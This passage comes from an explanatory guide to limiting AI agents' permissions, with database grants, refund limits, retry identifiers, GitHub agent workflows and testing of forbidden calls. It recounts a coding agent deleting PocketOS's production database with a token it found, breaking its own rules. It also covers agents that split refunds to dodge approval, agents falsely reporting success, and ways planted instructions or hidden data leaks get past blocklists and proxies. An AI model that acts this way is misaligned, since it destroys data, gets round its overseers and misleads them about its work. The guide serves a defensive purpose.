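A better check wouldn't solve this. Suppose the service waits T minutes before it looks, a sent message takes λ minutes to appear in the Sent folder, and the original request takes effect δ minutes after the timeout. The message becomes visible only at δ + λ. The service therefore sends a duplicate whenever

δ + λ > T

It can avoid this by waiting longer, but only if it knows the largest possible δ. Li proves that no policy based on checking alone can rule out duplicates without such a bound. When delays in the simulation ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour produced exactly one effect in 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 minutes.

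A check can lead to more duplicated actions if it gives false confidence. In episodes where the action had taken effect and the service couldn't recognise repeats, the strongest models duplicated 28% of actions that they could look up in an up-to-date list. They duplicated only 13% of actions that they couldn't look up, mostly because they asked a person instead.

Gmail deletes a draft when it sends it, so a second request to send the same draft should fail if the first has gone through. Google documents the deletion but doesn't guarantee what happens when two requests arrive together, so the shop should test this before relying on it. The shop would lose this protection if it stored drafts in the help desk. A rare duplicate of an email with an apology and a refund date would be embarrassing but acceptable, whereas the shop shouldn't accept the same risk for a payment.

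These failures remain in the mail part:

| Failure | How it shows in the log |
|---|---|
| Ana approves a wrong text | Approval within seconds of opening the page, or a complaint about a reply that passed every check |
| Someone else writes to the shop as Clara | The address on the ticket differs from the one on her customer record |
| A program sends mail with a stolen token | A message in the Sent folder without a matching entry from the executing service |
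| Clara gets the reply twice | "Outcome unknown", followed by two sent messages for one proposal number |
| The reply never goes out | An approved proposal that is still waiting after its approval has expired |

Mail sent with the stolen token does not appear in the shop's own log. To find it, the shop has to compare the log with the Sent folder, which a short script can do every night.

### A database account that can only propose

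The agent's database account can read customer data and add rows to a table of proposals. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator sets this up with a few statements:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON tickets, customers, payments TO support_agent;
GRANT INSERT (ticket_id, customer_id, new_address)
   ON proposals TO support_agent;

GRANT SELECT ON tickets, customers, proposals TO reviewer;
GRANT INSERT (proposal_id, seen_version) ON approvals TO reviewer;

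REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION apply_address(bigint) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION apply_address(bigint) TO executing_service;
```

The agent's account has no permission to update or delete anything. If the model writes `UPDATE customers`, whether because of a planted instruction or for any other reason, the database returns an error. The agent also can't change a proposal that Omar has already read, though it can add another one.

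The second statement names three columns because the database fills in the rest, including the time, the status and the account that made the proposal, so the agent can't backdate a proposal or submit one under another name. Another rule on the table requires the ticket to belong to the customer in the proposal, so the database rejects a proposal to change a different customer's address.

The `REVOKE` statement is easy to forget. PostgreSQL lets every account run a new function by default, and `apply_address` has to run with its owner's permissions to change the customer table. Without the `REVOKE`, the agent could run it too, and the function's own check for an approved proposal would be the only safeguard against unapproved changes.

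The first statement is too broad because it covers all 40,000 customers. The agent normally looks customers up through `find_customer`, which runs one fixed query for the customer on the ticket. If the agent can also write its own queries, the database itself should limit which rows the agent can read. PostgreSQL supports rules for this, but they must read the current ticket from a table that the agent can't write to. If a rule reads the ticket number from a database session setting instead, the agent can change the setting and see another customer's record.

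### Applying the new address

Omar's review page shows him the current address, 12 Hafenstrasse, next to the proposed one. It also stores the version number of the address he saw, which was 7. The database adds 1 to this number whenever anybody changes the address, whether through the help desk, the website or a direct query. After the approval, the executing service calls this function:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION apply_address(p bigint) RETURNS text
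LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER SET search_path = shop, pg_temp
AS $$
DECLARE
  prop proposals%ROWTYPE;
  v    integer;
BEGIN
  SELECT * INTO prop FROM proposals
   WHERE id = p AND status = 'open' FOR UPDATE;
  IF NOT FOUND THEN RETURN 'not open'; END IF;

  SELECT seen_version INTO v FROM approvals
   WHERE proposal_id = p AND expires_at > now();
  IF NOT FOUND THEN RETURN 'no valid approval'; END IF;

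  UPDATE customers SET address = prop.new_address
   WHERE id = prop.customer_id AND address_version = v;
  IF NOT FOUND THEN
    UPDATE proposals SET status = 'stale' WHERE id = p;
    RETURN 'record changed';
  END IF;

  UPDATE proposals SET status = 'applied' WHERE id = p;
  RETURN 'applied';
END $$;
```

The function first finds the proposal and locks it, so a second copy of the service has to wait and then finds the proposal closed. Next it looks for an approval that hasn't expired. It changes the address only if the version number is still the one Omar saw. It compares the version and changes the address in a single statement, so no one else can alter the record in between.

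By the time the service calls the function at 14:15, Clara has corrected her address on the website, and the version number is 8. The `UPDATE` finds no row with version 7, so the function marks the proposal as stale and returns "record changed". Without the version check, the service would have replaced the correct house number with the wrong one, under Omar's valid approval. Clara's record is now correct, so the agent doesn't need to propose another change.

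The version number covers only the address. If it covered the whole record, a new phone number would also invalidate Omar's approval, and staff would soon look for ways around a check that failed so often.

Several failures can still get through:

- Someone who has taken over Clara's email account asks for the new address. Every check passes and the log looks perfect. The only sign may be an expensive order soon afterwards, so the shop also sends a notice to the phone number on record.
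- Omar approves an address that the agent copied wrongly. The log shows an applied proposal followed by a returned parcel or a second correction.
- The agent fills the queue with proposals. The log shows many open rows from one account within a few minutes, and a limit on open proposals for each ticket would stop most of them.
- Staff and the agent keep working on the same record. "Record changed" appears repeatedly for one customer.
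- A program with a broader database account changes addresses directly. The version number goes up, but no proposal, staff login or customer login explains the change.

### Refund limits with numbers

The shop's refund limits depend on how much it has already refunded for the same order.

| Total refunds on the order, including this one | Approval |
|---|---|
| up to €20 | none from a person, because a fixed rule checks the request |
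| over €20 and up to €200 | one Refund Approver |
| over €200 | two different Refund Approvers |

All refunds that agents request on one day may add up to at most €500. After that, staff have to handle refunds themselves.

The limits use the order's total because an agent could otherwise split Clara's €40 into two refunds of €20 and avoid Omar. It could do this without bad intentions, since splitting the amount is an obvious way to finish the task if a €40 request has to wait and a €20 request goes through at once. For refunds over €200, the database allows each approver only one approval per proposal, so Omar can't approve the same refund twice.

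Even if the agent followed a planted instruction and the approvers agreed to everything, the daily limit would keep the shop's loss to €500 before somebody had to look into it. But 25 automatic refunds of €20 also use up the limit, so a shop with 400 tickets a day may well need a higher one, or a separate limit for automatic refunds.

### Two agents and one daily limit

At 14:15 the shop has paid €440 in refunds. The executing service starts on Clara's €40. At the same moment, a second copy of the service starts on a refund of €35 that another agent requested for ticket 4480. Both read the same total:

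440 + 40 = 480, which is within 500

440 + 35 = 475, which is within 500

Both pass the check and both pay. The day's total is now €515, although each refund was within the limit when the service checked it. Zhou and Zhang recommend reserving part of a shared limit before acting, with the check and the reservation as one indivisible step. For Clara's refund, which has the proposal number 9012, the service runs:

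```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO refund_payments (proposal_id, amount, status)
VALUES (9012, 40, 'reserved');

UPDATE refund_days SET reserved = reserved + 40
 WHERE day = current_date
   AND paid + reserved + 40 <= 500;
COMMIT;
```

If the `UPDATE` changes one row, the reservation has succeeded and the service may contact the payment provider. If it changes none, the service rolls back both statements and refuses the refund. When two copies run this at once, the database makes one wait. The copy handling ticket 4480 then calculates 440 + 40 + 35 = 515 and is refused, and the refund goes to a member of staff.

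The table `refund_payments` accepts each proposal number only once. A program that tries to reserve the same refund again gets an error and doesn't use up another €40.

### One refund and a retry

The service has reserved the €40 and sends the payment request, but the connection times out. The service records the outcome as unknown and leaves the money reserved. If it released the €40, ticket 4480 could use it, and the total would reach €515 if the provider had already paid Clara. While the money stays reserved, other customers may have to wait, perhaps because of a refund that never happened. Zhou and Zhang describe both problems. Waiting is the lesser one here, provided somebody resolves the unknown outcome the same day.

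If Omar withdrew his approval now, that would block a retry, but it wouldn't show whether Clara has her money.

According to *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a retry is justified when either the service guarantees that repeating the operation with the same identifier has no further effect, or there is proof that the original attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later. A reply such as "payment not found" doesn't establish either condition, because the request may have failed, may still be running, or may have succeeded without yet appearing in the provider's records. If it is still running or has succeeded, an unprotected retry pays Clara twice.

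Clara's refund meets the first condition because the executing service sends the proposal number as the identifier with every attempt. At 14:25 the service receives confirmation that the payment went through and moves €40 from reserved to paid. As long as the provider makes at most one payment per identifier, the day's payments can't exceed the sum of paid and reserved, which never exceeds €500. The refund is complete and Ana has approved the corrected reply, so the service sends it.

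In Li's simulation, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% when every action accepted an identifier and nothing else changed. Agents reused the original identifier in 432 retries of requests that were still in progress, and none produced a duplicate. Of the 56 retries where the agent had sent no identifier the first time, 68% produced duplicates. In two other retries the agent made up a new identifier, and both produced duplicates.

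The identifier also has to be on the first request because networks occasionally deliver a request twice without reporting an error, so there is no retry in which to add it. Under ordinary conditions, the strongest models duplicated 74% of the actions affected by this fault. A better model wouldn't have helped much, because whether the service accepted identifiers explained far more of the variation than which model was acting.

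### Who chooses the identifier

A conventional program should choose the identifier for a retry, because a label may change the model's choice. In RetryBench, the prompt gave each model a valid identifier and sometimes displayed an invalid one beside it. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid identifier in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled the invalid one "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other OpenAI models, Sol and Terra, got all 40 right with every wording. The test covered only four invented software tasks, so its rates are weak evidence about refunds.

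The program also needs a sound rule for creating the identifier. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from four values:

k = hash(agent, action, content, time period)

This works for an immediate retry by the same agent. But if the periods are an hour long, an attempt at 14:59 and a retry at 15:01 get different identifiers. Two agents that request the same refund also get different identifiers. If the content includes the reason for the refund, so does one agent that rewords it. The proposal number avoids these problems because it stays the same for every attempt, whichever copy of the service makes it.

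A new proposal for the same purpose can look different from an earlier one, so the shop may miss it if it holds back only close matches. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may react to a timeout by changing the arguments, splitting the request or using another tool. If Clara's refund seems stuck, the agent might request two payments of €20 or suggest a voucher. The shop therefore accepts no other refund or voucher for an order while the outcome of a payment on it is unknown.

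Providers also keep identifiers for only a limited time. RetryBench assumes 24 hours, but real providers set their own periods. If a refund fails on Friday evening and the service retries it on Monday, the provider may treat it as a new request. Once the period has passed, the service should stop retrying and hand the refund to a person, who can check the provider's records before trying again.

| Remaining failure | How it shows in the log |
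|---|---|
| Nobody resolves an unknown outcome | A reservation that is more than an hour old |
| The provider has forgotten the identifier | Two payments at the provider with one proposal number |
| Small refunds use up the daily limit | A run of automatic refunds just under €20, then refusals |
| Staff pay refunds directly on the provider's website | Payments at the provider with no proposal number, missing from the daily total |
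| Omar approves a refund that isn't due | No technical sign, so someone has to review a sample of paid refunds |

The agent's own reports won't reveal these problems. In Li's simulation, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated something. The shop has to compare its refund table with the provider's statement every day and send any difference to someone who didn't approve the refunds.

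## Worked example: a coding agent that cannot publish, deploy, delete or call outside services alone

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to run their reservations, payments and customer records. A coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on, on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, which hosted the database.

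### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system, it ran into a credential that didn't match. According to Crane, it decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a disk in Railway's cloud. It looked for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could do anything else. The agent used it to send Railway a deletion request with a volume's ID. The API required no confirmation. The volume held production data, and its backups disappeared too.

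The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits what happened, although such explanations aren't reliable.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the command and agrees that the token's access was too broad, but disagrees with Crane about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane writes that every Railway token has full authority and that users have asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or one environment, and says that PocketOS had the broadest kind, partly because Railway's setup process didn't make the choice clear. A narrower token might not have helped, because it limits where the holder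 can act, while Crane also wanted limits on which operations a token allows. If the web domains belonged to production, a token for that environment alone might still have deleted the volume.

The accounts of the recovery differ mainly because people wrote them at different times. Crane posted more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. He had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes the backups as wiped and the outage as lasting 30 hours. In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is how long he had waited for an answer, and his customers were already working again with old data. Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway had recovered the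 whole database. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, but he doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. After the incident, Railway extended the same delay to its API.

| Step | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent decides to delete a volume | None that is reliable, since the written rules failed |
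| It finds a token in an unrelated file | A workspace that contains no credentials |
| The token allows volume deletion | A token limited to domain operations |
| The request reaches Railway's API | An outbound allow list without that address |
| A staging task deletes a production volume | A check of which environment the volume belongs to |
| The deletion takes effect at once | A delay during which someone can undo it |
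| The backups disappear too | Copies in an account the token can't reach |

PocketOS could have set up some of these controls itself, but only Railway could change how its API handled deletions. The allow list would not have stopped the deletion if the staging task legitimately needed Railway's API, because the deletion went to the same address as other requests.

### Pushing code without publishing it

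Suppose Mira, a developer at Ana's shop, asks a coding agent to make customers' order pages show pending refunds. The agent works in a container with a copy of the code, invented test data and no credentials. It may read, edit and delete anything there and run any command, because Mira can discard the container and make a new one from the shared repository. The repository stores the project's code and its history.

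The agent pushes its work to a branch, a separate line of changes, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version of the code. The agent doesn't have permission to merge it, so Jonas, another developer, reviews the pull request and merges it.

GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, has similar limits. For each task, it can push to only one branch, either a new one or the branch of an existing pull request where someone has mentioned it. It can't mark its pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. The person who requested the work can't approve the pull request either, because otherwise Mira could approve her own agent's change. When an automation starts the agent on a schedule, the person who created the automation can't approve the resulting pull request.

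These limits don't make a repository require approvals in the first place. The shop therefore sets rules for the main branch:

- Changes arrive only through a pull request.
- Someone other than the requester approves the latest version.
- The shop's tests pass.
- Nobody can bypass the rules, including administrators.

The agent has no permission to edit these rules. The word "latest" matters because otherwise the agent could push another change after Jonas's review and keep his approval. GitHub has a setting that cancels approvals when new changes arrive.

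Running the tests also carries a risk, because a pull request can change them. The tests may then include code that the agent wrote, perhaps running on a machine that holds secrets. By default, GitHub's automated jobs don't start on Copilot's pull requests until somebody with write access has reviewed the code and clicked a button. An administrator can turn off this requirement, which is reasonable if the test machine has no secrets and no access to live systems.

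All this assumes a private repository. In a public one, anyone can read a branch as soon as the agent pushes it, so pushing it publishes it. If the shop maintains open-source software, the agent should work in a private copy until someone reviews the change. The agent has no credential for the public package registry. A conventional program uploads a package after Jonas approves that exact version.

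### An agent that reads and jobs that write

GitHub Agentic Workflows run agents automatically, for example to review dependencies or draft documentation fixes. GitHub (2026) released them as a public preview on 11 June. They run on GitHub Actions, the company's system for automated jobs, where everything in a job normally shares the same machine and can read the same keys. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the designers assumed an agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't. They divided the work into stages:

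1. *Read.* The agent runs with read-only permissions. A proxy holds the key for the language model and a gateway holds the keys for other services, so the agent's container has neither.
2. *Request.* When the agent wants to change something, it submits a structured request, such as one to open a pull request. The system stores the request without acting on it.
3. *Check.* After the agent exits, conventional filters discard operations that the workflow's author didn't allow, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets. A separate job uses a language model to look for malicious code and leaks. If this job objects, the workflow stops before anything changes.
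4. *Write.* Separate jobs carry out the remaining requests. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, each has only the permissions for its own kind of operation, so the job that posts comments can't change code.

This resembles the division on the support desk between the agent and the executing service, except that a person doesn't necessarily approve each request. That is acceptable for a comment or a draft pull request, which staff can easily close. But GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the reference for these requests, also lists ones that merge a pull request or approve a waiting job. An agent allowed to submit reviews of any type can also submit approving ones. An organisation that enables these options could give the agent back the power that its branch rules took away. The shop leaves out merging and job approval and limits the agent's reviews to comments.

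If an author leaves out the output configuration, GitHub still allows the creation of one issue (an entry in the project's task list), so even the narrowest role needs an explicit setting.

Some files deserve more protection because they affect what later runs may do. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* names package manifests, which list the outside code a project downloads, along with agents' instruction files and security settings. The workflow's policy determines what happens when one of these files changes, and the shop should choose that policy itself instead of relying on a default. One option is to request a human review, but only the branch rule enforces human approval. GitHub warns that a successful review request doesn't prove that the repository enforces it.

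GitHub's post reports no attack rates, so the design has to be judged on how it works. The strongest protection is the agent's lack of write permission, which doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. The model-based check is weaker because it uses the same AI engine as the workflow.

### A separate decision to release

If the shop released every merged change automatically, Jonas's approval of the code would also put it live, perhaps on a Friday evening when nobody is on duty. The shop therefore uses a pipeline for releases, a conventional program that builds the software and installs it on the live servers. The pipeline has its own identity and the only credential for those servers.

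On GitHub, the shop can do this with a protected environment. An administrator stores the credential there, names the people who may approve a release, and restricts the environment to the main branch. A job that needs the credential waits until one of those people approves it. The agent has a separate environment. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* explains that Copilot receives only the secrets someone has added to that environment, not those of the repository or organisation. This protection ends if a colleague copies the release credential into the agent's environment to make a failing test pass.

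The release of Mira's change goes as follows:

1. Jonas approves the pull request and merges it at 11:00.
2. The pipeline builds the new version and records its fingerprint.
3. Lena, who is responsible for the live system, looks at the changes and the test results and approves the release at 14:00.
4. The pipeline receives the credential and installs the build with that fingerprint.

The fingerprint keeps a change that someone merged while Lena was reading from going live with hers, as would happen if the pipeline installed "the latest build" instead.

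A release can also delete data. Updates often include instructions that restructure the database, and one of these might remove a column the new code no longer uses. Lena's review page should show such instructions separately, and the pipeline should back up the data before running them, because reinstalling the previous build wouldn't bring the column back.

The file that defines the pipeline is in the repository, so the agent can edit it on its branch. The edited pipeline can't obtain the credential from that branch, because the environment accepts only the main branch. But once Jonas merges the edit, the pipeline can run with the credential after Lena's next approval. A one-line change to that file may therefore need more careful review than a two-hundred-line change to the order page.

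### What a name refers to

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) argues that many exploits against coding agents work because a check approves a name and a later step acts on whatever object the name then refers to. Suppose a rule forbids an agent to read `.env`, a file of passwords, but the project also contains `config.txt`, a link to `.env`. A check that compares names would let the agent read the passwords through `config.txt`. In an incident Commey cites, six coding assistants wrote to a file in the user's home directory through such a link, while their approval dialogs showed the link's name.

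A fingerprint of the request doesn't solve this, because the request can stay the same while what it refers to changes. Commey found this problem in an early version of his own system. An agent asked to read `cert.txt`, a link to a harmless test certificate, and the reviewer approved. The agent then redirected the link to `.env` and used the approval, which still matched because the text of the request hadn't changed.

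Let ρ(n, t) be the object to which the name n refers at time t. If a reviewer approves an operation at t₀ and the system carries it out at t₁, the check has to confirm that

ρ(n, t₁) = ρ(n, t₀)

and that the policy allows the operation on that object. The object's condition matters as well as its identity, as it did for Clara's address. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an approval to pay an invoice lapses if the company blocks the vendor before the payment goes out. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) applies both conditions to deletion. If a user asks an agent to delete record rec-123 because it is a duplicate, the permission covers only that record. The system first calculates what the deletion would affect, and it refuses to go ahead if the target changes afterwards.

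At PocketOS, the volume's ID was exact, but nothing checked the volume against the task. In the shop's system, the agent can request the deletion of a live resource by giving its ID and a reason. A conventional program then looks up the resource's environment, the services that use it and the time of the last write, and shows them to Lena. She would see "production, in use, last written four seconds ago" instead of an ID. The program repeats the lookup immediately before scheduling the deletion.

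Commey's system applies this kind of check to everything a coding agent does on a computer. The agent runs in a sandbox with no direct access to the project's files, other programs or the network. It sends each request to a broker, which identifies the actual object the request refers to before deciding whether to allow it. Commey tested the system with 74 scripted attacks, including replays of 10 publicly disclosed incidents.

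| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| A list of allowed tools | 66 |
| The list, plus a sandbox for the commands the agent runs | 56 |
| Commey's system | 2 |

His system also held 14 attacks for a human reviewer, and the test counted these as contained. If a tired reviewer approved them all, the number of attacks that got through could rise to 16. Commey wrote the attacks as well as the defence, used one small Python project, and only approximated the sandboxes that commercial agents use. The gap still suggests that checking names is a poor defence, but the exact figures wouldn't apply to another company's system.

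The protection also interfered with ordinary work. The agent completed 43 of 46 single operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. One workflow failed because the system stops programs from starting other programs, which many build tools need to do. For most teams, it would be easier to allow programs to do this inside a disposable container and apply the strict checks only to anything that leaves it.

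### Slow deletion and separate backups

Soft deletion hides an item and removes it only after a delay. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the loss and reverse it:

delay > time to notice + time to restore

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour deletion delay would have been ample. A less obvious loss could take longer to notice. If Ana's shop closes at 18:00 on Friday and opens at 9:00 on Monday, the invoice archive might go unchecked for 63 hours. The shop therefore delays deletions by seven days, and a program tells Lena about each one when it is scheduled. The agent is not permitted to shorten the delay or empty the store of deleted items.

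The delay protects the data but doesn't keep the service running. If someone deletes the live database, the website fails at once and stays down until a person undoes the deletion. Soft deletion is also wrong for personal data that the shop must erase promptly at a customer's request, so staff handle those requests through a separate procedure that the agent can't start.

Backups cover what the delay misses, provided no single credential can delete both the live data and its backups. Crane complained that a snapshot stored with the original disappears with it. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too, but a customer who relies only on the provider's copies still depends on one company's software. The shop keeps its backups in an account with a different provider, where a program copies the database every night using a read-only credential. The live system has no credential for the backup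 account, so an agent that took over the live system still couldn't access the copies. Nightly copies limit the loss to about a day of data, compared with the three months that PocketOS faced losing before Railway recovered its data. Once a month, Lena restores a backup to an empty server to check that it works.

### Outbound traffic

The agent's container can reach the internet only through a proxy, which refuses any destination not on a short list. Copilot cloud agent has a similar firewall. It always allows the hosts Copilot needs to work with GitHub and, by default, a recommended list of hosts for downloading dependencies. When it blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, where the reviewer will see it. Since April, an organisation's administrators have been able to set the list for all repositories and decide whether repository administrators may add to it, according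 to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). The default still leaves these decisions to each repository, so a company that wants one list has to change the setting.

Besides leaking data, an agent can reach other organisations' systems. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had done this during security evaluations.

The shop's list distinguishes fetching from submitting.

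| Destination | May fetch | May submit |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider | the model's replies | the agent's context |
| The shop's package store | packages the shop has vetted | nothing |
| The code host | the assigned repository | its own branch and pull request |
| Everything else | nothing | nothing |

An ordinary list of domains can't enforce this. Web traffic is usually encrypted, and a proxy that doesn't decrypt it can identify the host the agent contacts but can't distinguish downloads from uploads. Even with decryption, a download can leak data through its URL, as `fetch_page` can.

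If the shop's package store forwarded every unknown name to a public registry, the agent could send data out by putting it in a package name. A name of 64 letters and digits has 36⁶⁴ possible values, so it can carry about 331 bits, more than enough for a 256-bit secret key. The store therefore holds its own copies of the vetted packages and never forwards a request. A developer who needs a new package asks Jonas to add it.

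The agent can still leak data through an allowed host. The two attacks that defeated Commey's system both sent an access key to an approved service, one in a simple encoding and the other split across two requests. His system scanned outgoing requests for keys, but scanning mostly finds undisguised ones. A planted instruction might also contain the attacker's login for an approved service, such as the code host. The agent would then upload the shop's code to the attacker's account, at an address the list permits. To prevent this, the shop's proxy decrypts traffic to the code host, removes any credential the agent supplies and adds the shop's own.

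Keeping valuable data away from any agent that can send it out is safer still, as Commey also suggests. Mira's agent has no passwords or customer records to leak, but it does have the source code, so the shop has to either trust the model provider with the code or run the model itself.

Any other submission needs an approval that covers both the destination and the content. *ZeroGate* (2026) treats these as separate obligations, because checking only the destination would allow a different document to be sent there. If Mira's agent finds a fault in an open-source library, it can draft a report for the library's public issue tracker. Jonas approves the tracker and the exact text, and then a conventional program posts the report.

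### Who holds and who approves each action

The shop divides the permissions among the agent, three conventional programs and the staff. In a smaller team, Jonas might have to do Lena's job as well. The shop would then lose independent review of each release, but the agent still couldn't release anything.

| Class | Who can carry it out | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| read | The agent, for the assigned repository and test data | Nobody, within the task |
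| write | The agent, in its container and on its own branch | Nobody, until the change reaches the main branch, which needs Jonas |
| approve | Jonas for code and public posts, Lena for releases and deletions | Neither can pass this permission to an agent |
| send | The posting program, for messages to named people outside the team | Jonas, for the exact text and recipients |
| publish | The posting program, for packages and public reports | Jonas, for the exact version or text |
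| deploy | The release pipeline | Lena, for one build |
| delete | The agent in its container, and the deletion program for live resources | Nobody in the container, Lena for live resources |
| external call | The agent, through the proxy, to listed destinations | Nobody for listed destinations, Jonas for any other |

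## Testing the permissions and keeping them narrow

A role matrix sets out what an agent may do, but the systems that enforce it may be configured differently. If Lena has to decide whether the support agent is ready for real tickets, she needs to know whether it attempts forbidden actions and whether those actions would succeed. If the agent never attempts one during testing, a missing control can go unnoticed.

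*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that published tests of defences often mix up these two questions. If a model ignores a planted instruction, the attack fails and the defence is credited, even though it never had to block anything. Lena therefore tests the controls first, without the model.

### Attempting every forbidden call

The support desk has four systems: tickets, mail, customer records and refunds. Lena adds a fifth, the store of roles, approvals and logs, because an agent that could change it could remove its other limits. A table of eight action classes and five systems has 40 cells. The agent may read and write in the first four systems, within limits, which covers 8 cells. The other 32 are forbidden.

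She writes a short program that runs where the agent runs and uses the agent's own credentials. With an administrator's credential, she would be testing the administrator's permissions. The program attempts the operations in each forbidden cell on dummy targets, such as an invented customer or an email address she controls. A cell passes if:

- the system refuses the call
- the target is unchanged afterwards
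- the log contains an entry for the attempt

Lena checks the target because a service can return an error after it has carried out the operation. A missing log entry counts as a failure because, without one, staff wouldn't find out about a real attempt.

Some cells contain no operation (nobody can deploy a ticket, for example), but Lena checks the inventory before marking one empty. Other cells contain several operations, such as all the ways to delete a customer. The program also tries each route to a service. A cell fails if the gateway refuses to send mail but the mail service accepts a direct request from the agent's machine.

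The program must also make the permitted calls, and these must succeed. Otherwise, a test run with an expired credential would appear to pass, because the system would refuse all 32 forbidden calls.

A cell protected only by a list of forbidden commands needs many more attempts. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes ShellSieve, which used a language model to propose ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub and tested those bypasses in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

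### The right tool with the wrong arguments

The 8 permitted cells need testing too, because the agent's permissions there have limits. Lena's program tests those limits by specifying a customer who isn't on the ticket, leaving out the customer, and requesting a refund larger than the payment.

Ajar does this systematically. In one of its banking tasks, an agent has to raise a rent payment to 1,200. A planted instruction asks for the same tool, but with a different payment and the attacker's account. Ajar takes the known correct sequence of calls for a task and, at each step, asks the defence about calls that the task doesn't need. It never runs the agent. The score weights each unneeded call c by its potential harm w(c):

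leakage = (sum of w(c) over unneeded calls allowed) / (sum of w(c) over all unneeded calls)

The weight is 1 for a reversible read of the user's own data and 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people, with 3 and 9 in between. If a defence faces three needless calendar reads and one needless transfer, its leakage is 3/30, or 0.1, if it allows only the reads, and 27/30, or 0.9, if it allows only the transfer.

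Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 tests from AgentDojo's 97 tasks. These results are for defences that used Claude Sonnet 5 to write policies or judge calls, plus two reference points.

| Defence | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Drop in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the tools the task needs, with any arguments | 0.36 | 100% | not measured |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 0.30 | not measured | 3.4 points |
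| AC4A | 0.11 | 71.5% | 35.1 points |
| Progent | 0.10 | 90.2% | none |
| Exact arguments, taken from the known solution | 0.002 | 91% | not measured |

A list of tool names leaves more than a third of the weighted privilege open, so a test that checks only names will miss a lot. AC4A and Progent leak about the same amount, but AC4A blocks far more legitimate work. Auto mode's leakage score is high partly because it is meant to block dangerous actions rather than every unneeded one. Its leakage rises to 0.54 if every unneeded call counts equally, which suggests that the calls it allows are mostly the less harmful ones. The benchmark's own checks confirm only 27% of Ajar's labels, and the rest depend on Ajar's rules about what a task needs.

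Lena can test a database permission once after each change. If a model writes the policy or judges the call, she should repeat the test, because two runs on identical input produced the same verdict only 91.2% to 98.1% of the time.

### What 300 clean runs support

Lena runs the agent on old tickets in an isolated copy of the support desk to find out how often it tries something forbidden. She leaves the forbidden actions technically possible there, as AuthorizationBench does, and uses the same prompts as in real work.

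Suppose the agent oversteps with probability p on each run, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean runs, Lena can therefore claim only that the rate is below about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives almost the same number, 299 approximately independent trials, for a less than 5% risk of wrongly passing a system whose rate is 1%.

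| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Oversteps a day at that rate, with 400 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 40 |
| 300 | about 1% | 4 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 0.4 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 0.04 |

One violation in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. Lena has to count that violation, because if she discarded each failed batch and tried again without changing anything, an agent with a true violation rate of 1% would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one clean batch in ten attempts.

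The runs also have to be independent. Lena could get 300 runs by testing ten tickets thirty times each, but an agent that handles a ticket safely once will often do so again. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) raises this problem with developers' published results, one of which covers repeated attempts at a single task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that runs within a group count separately if their results are unrelated, but count as one observation if they are perfectly correlated. In the worst case, Lena has ten observations and an upper bound of about 26%. The usual correction for groups doesn't help here, because it relies on variation between scores, and clean runs all have the same score. She should use 300 different tickets.

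Zero violations may also mean that nobody looked carefully enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes this point about medical trials that report no side effects. If Lena's method detects only a fraction d of violations, the bound becomes

p < 3/(n × d)

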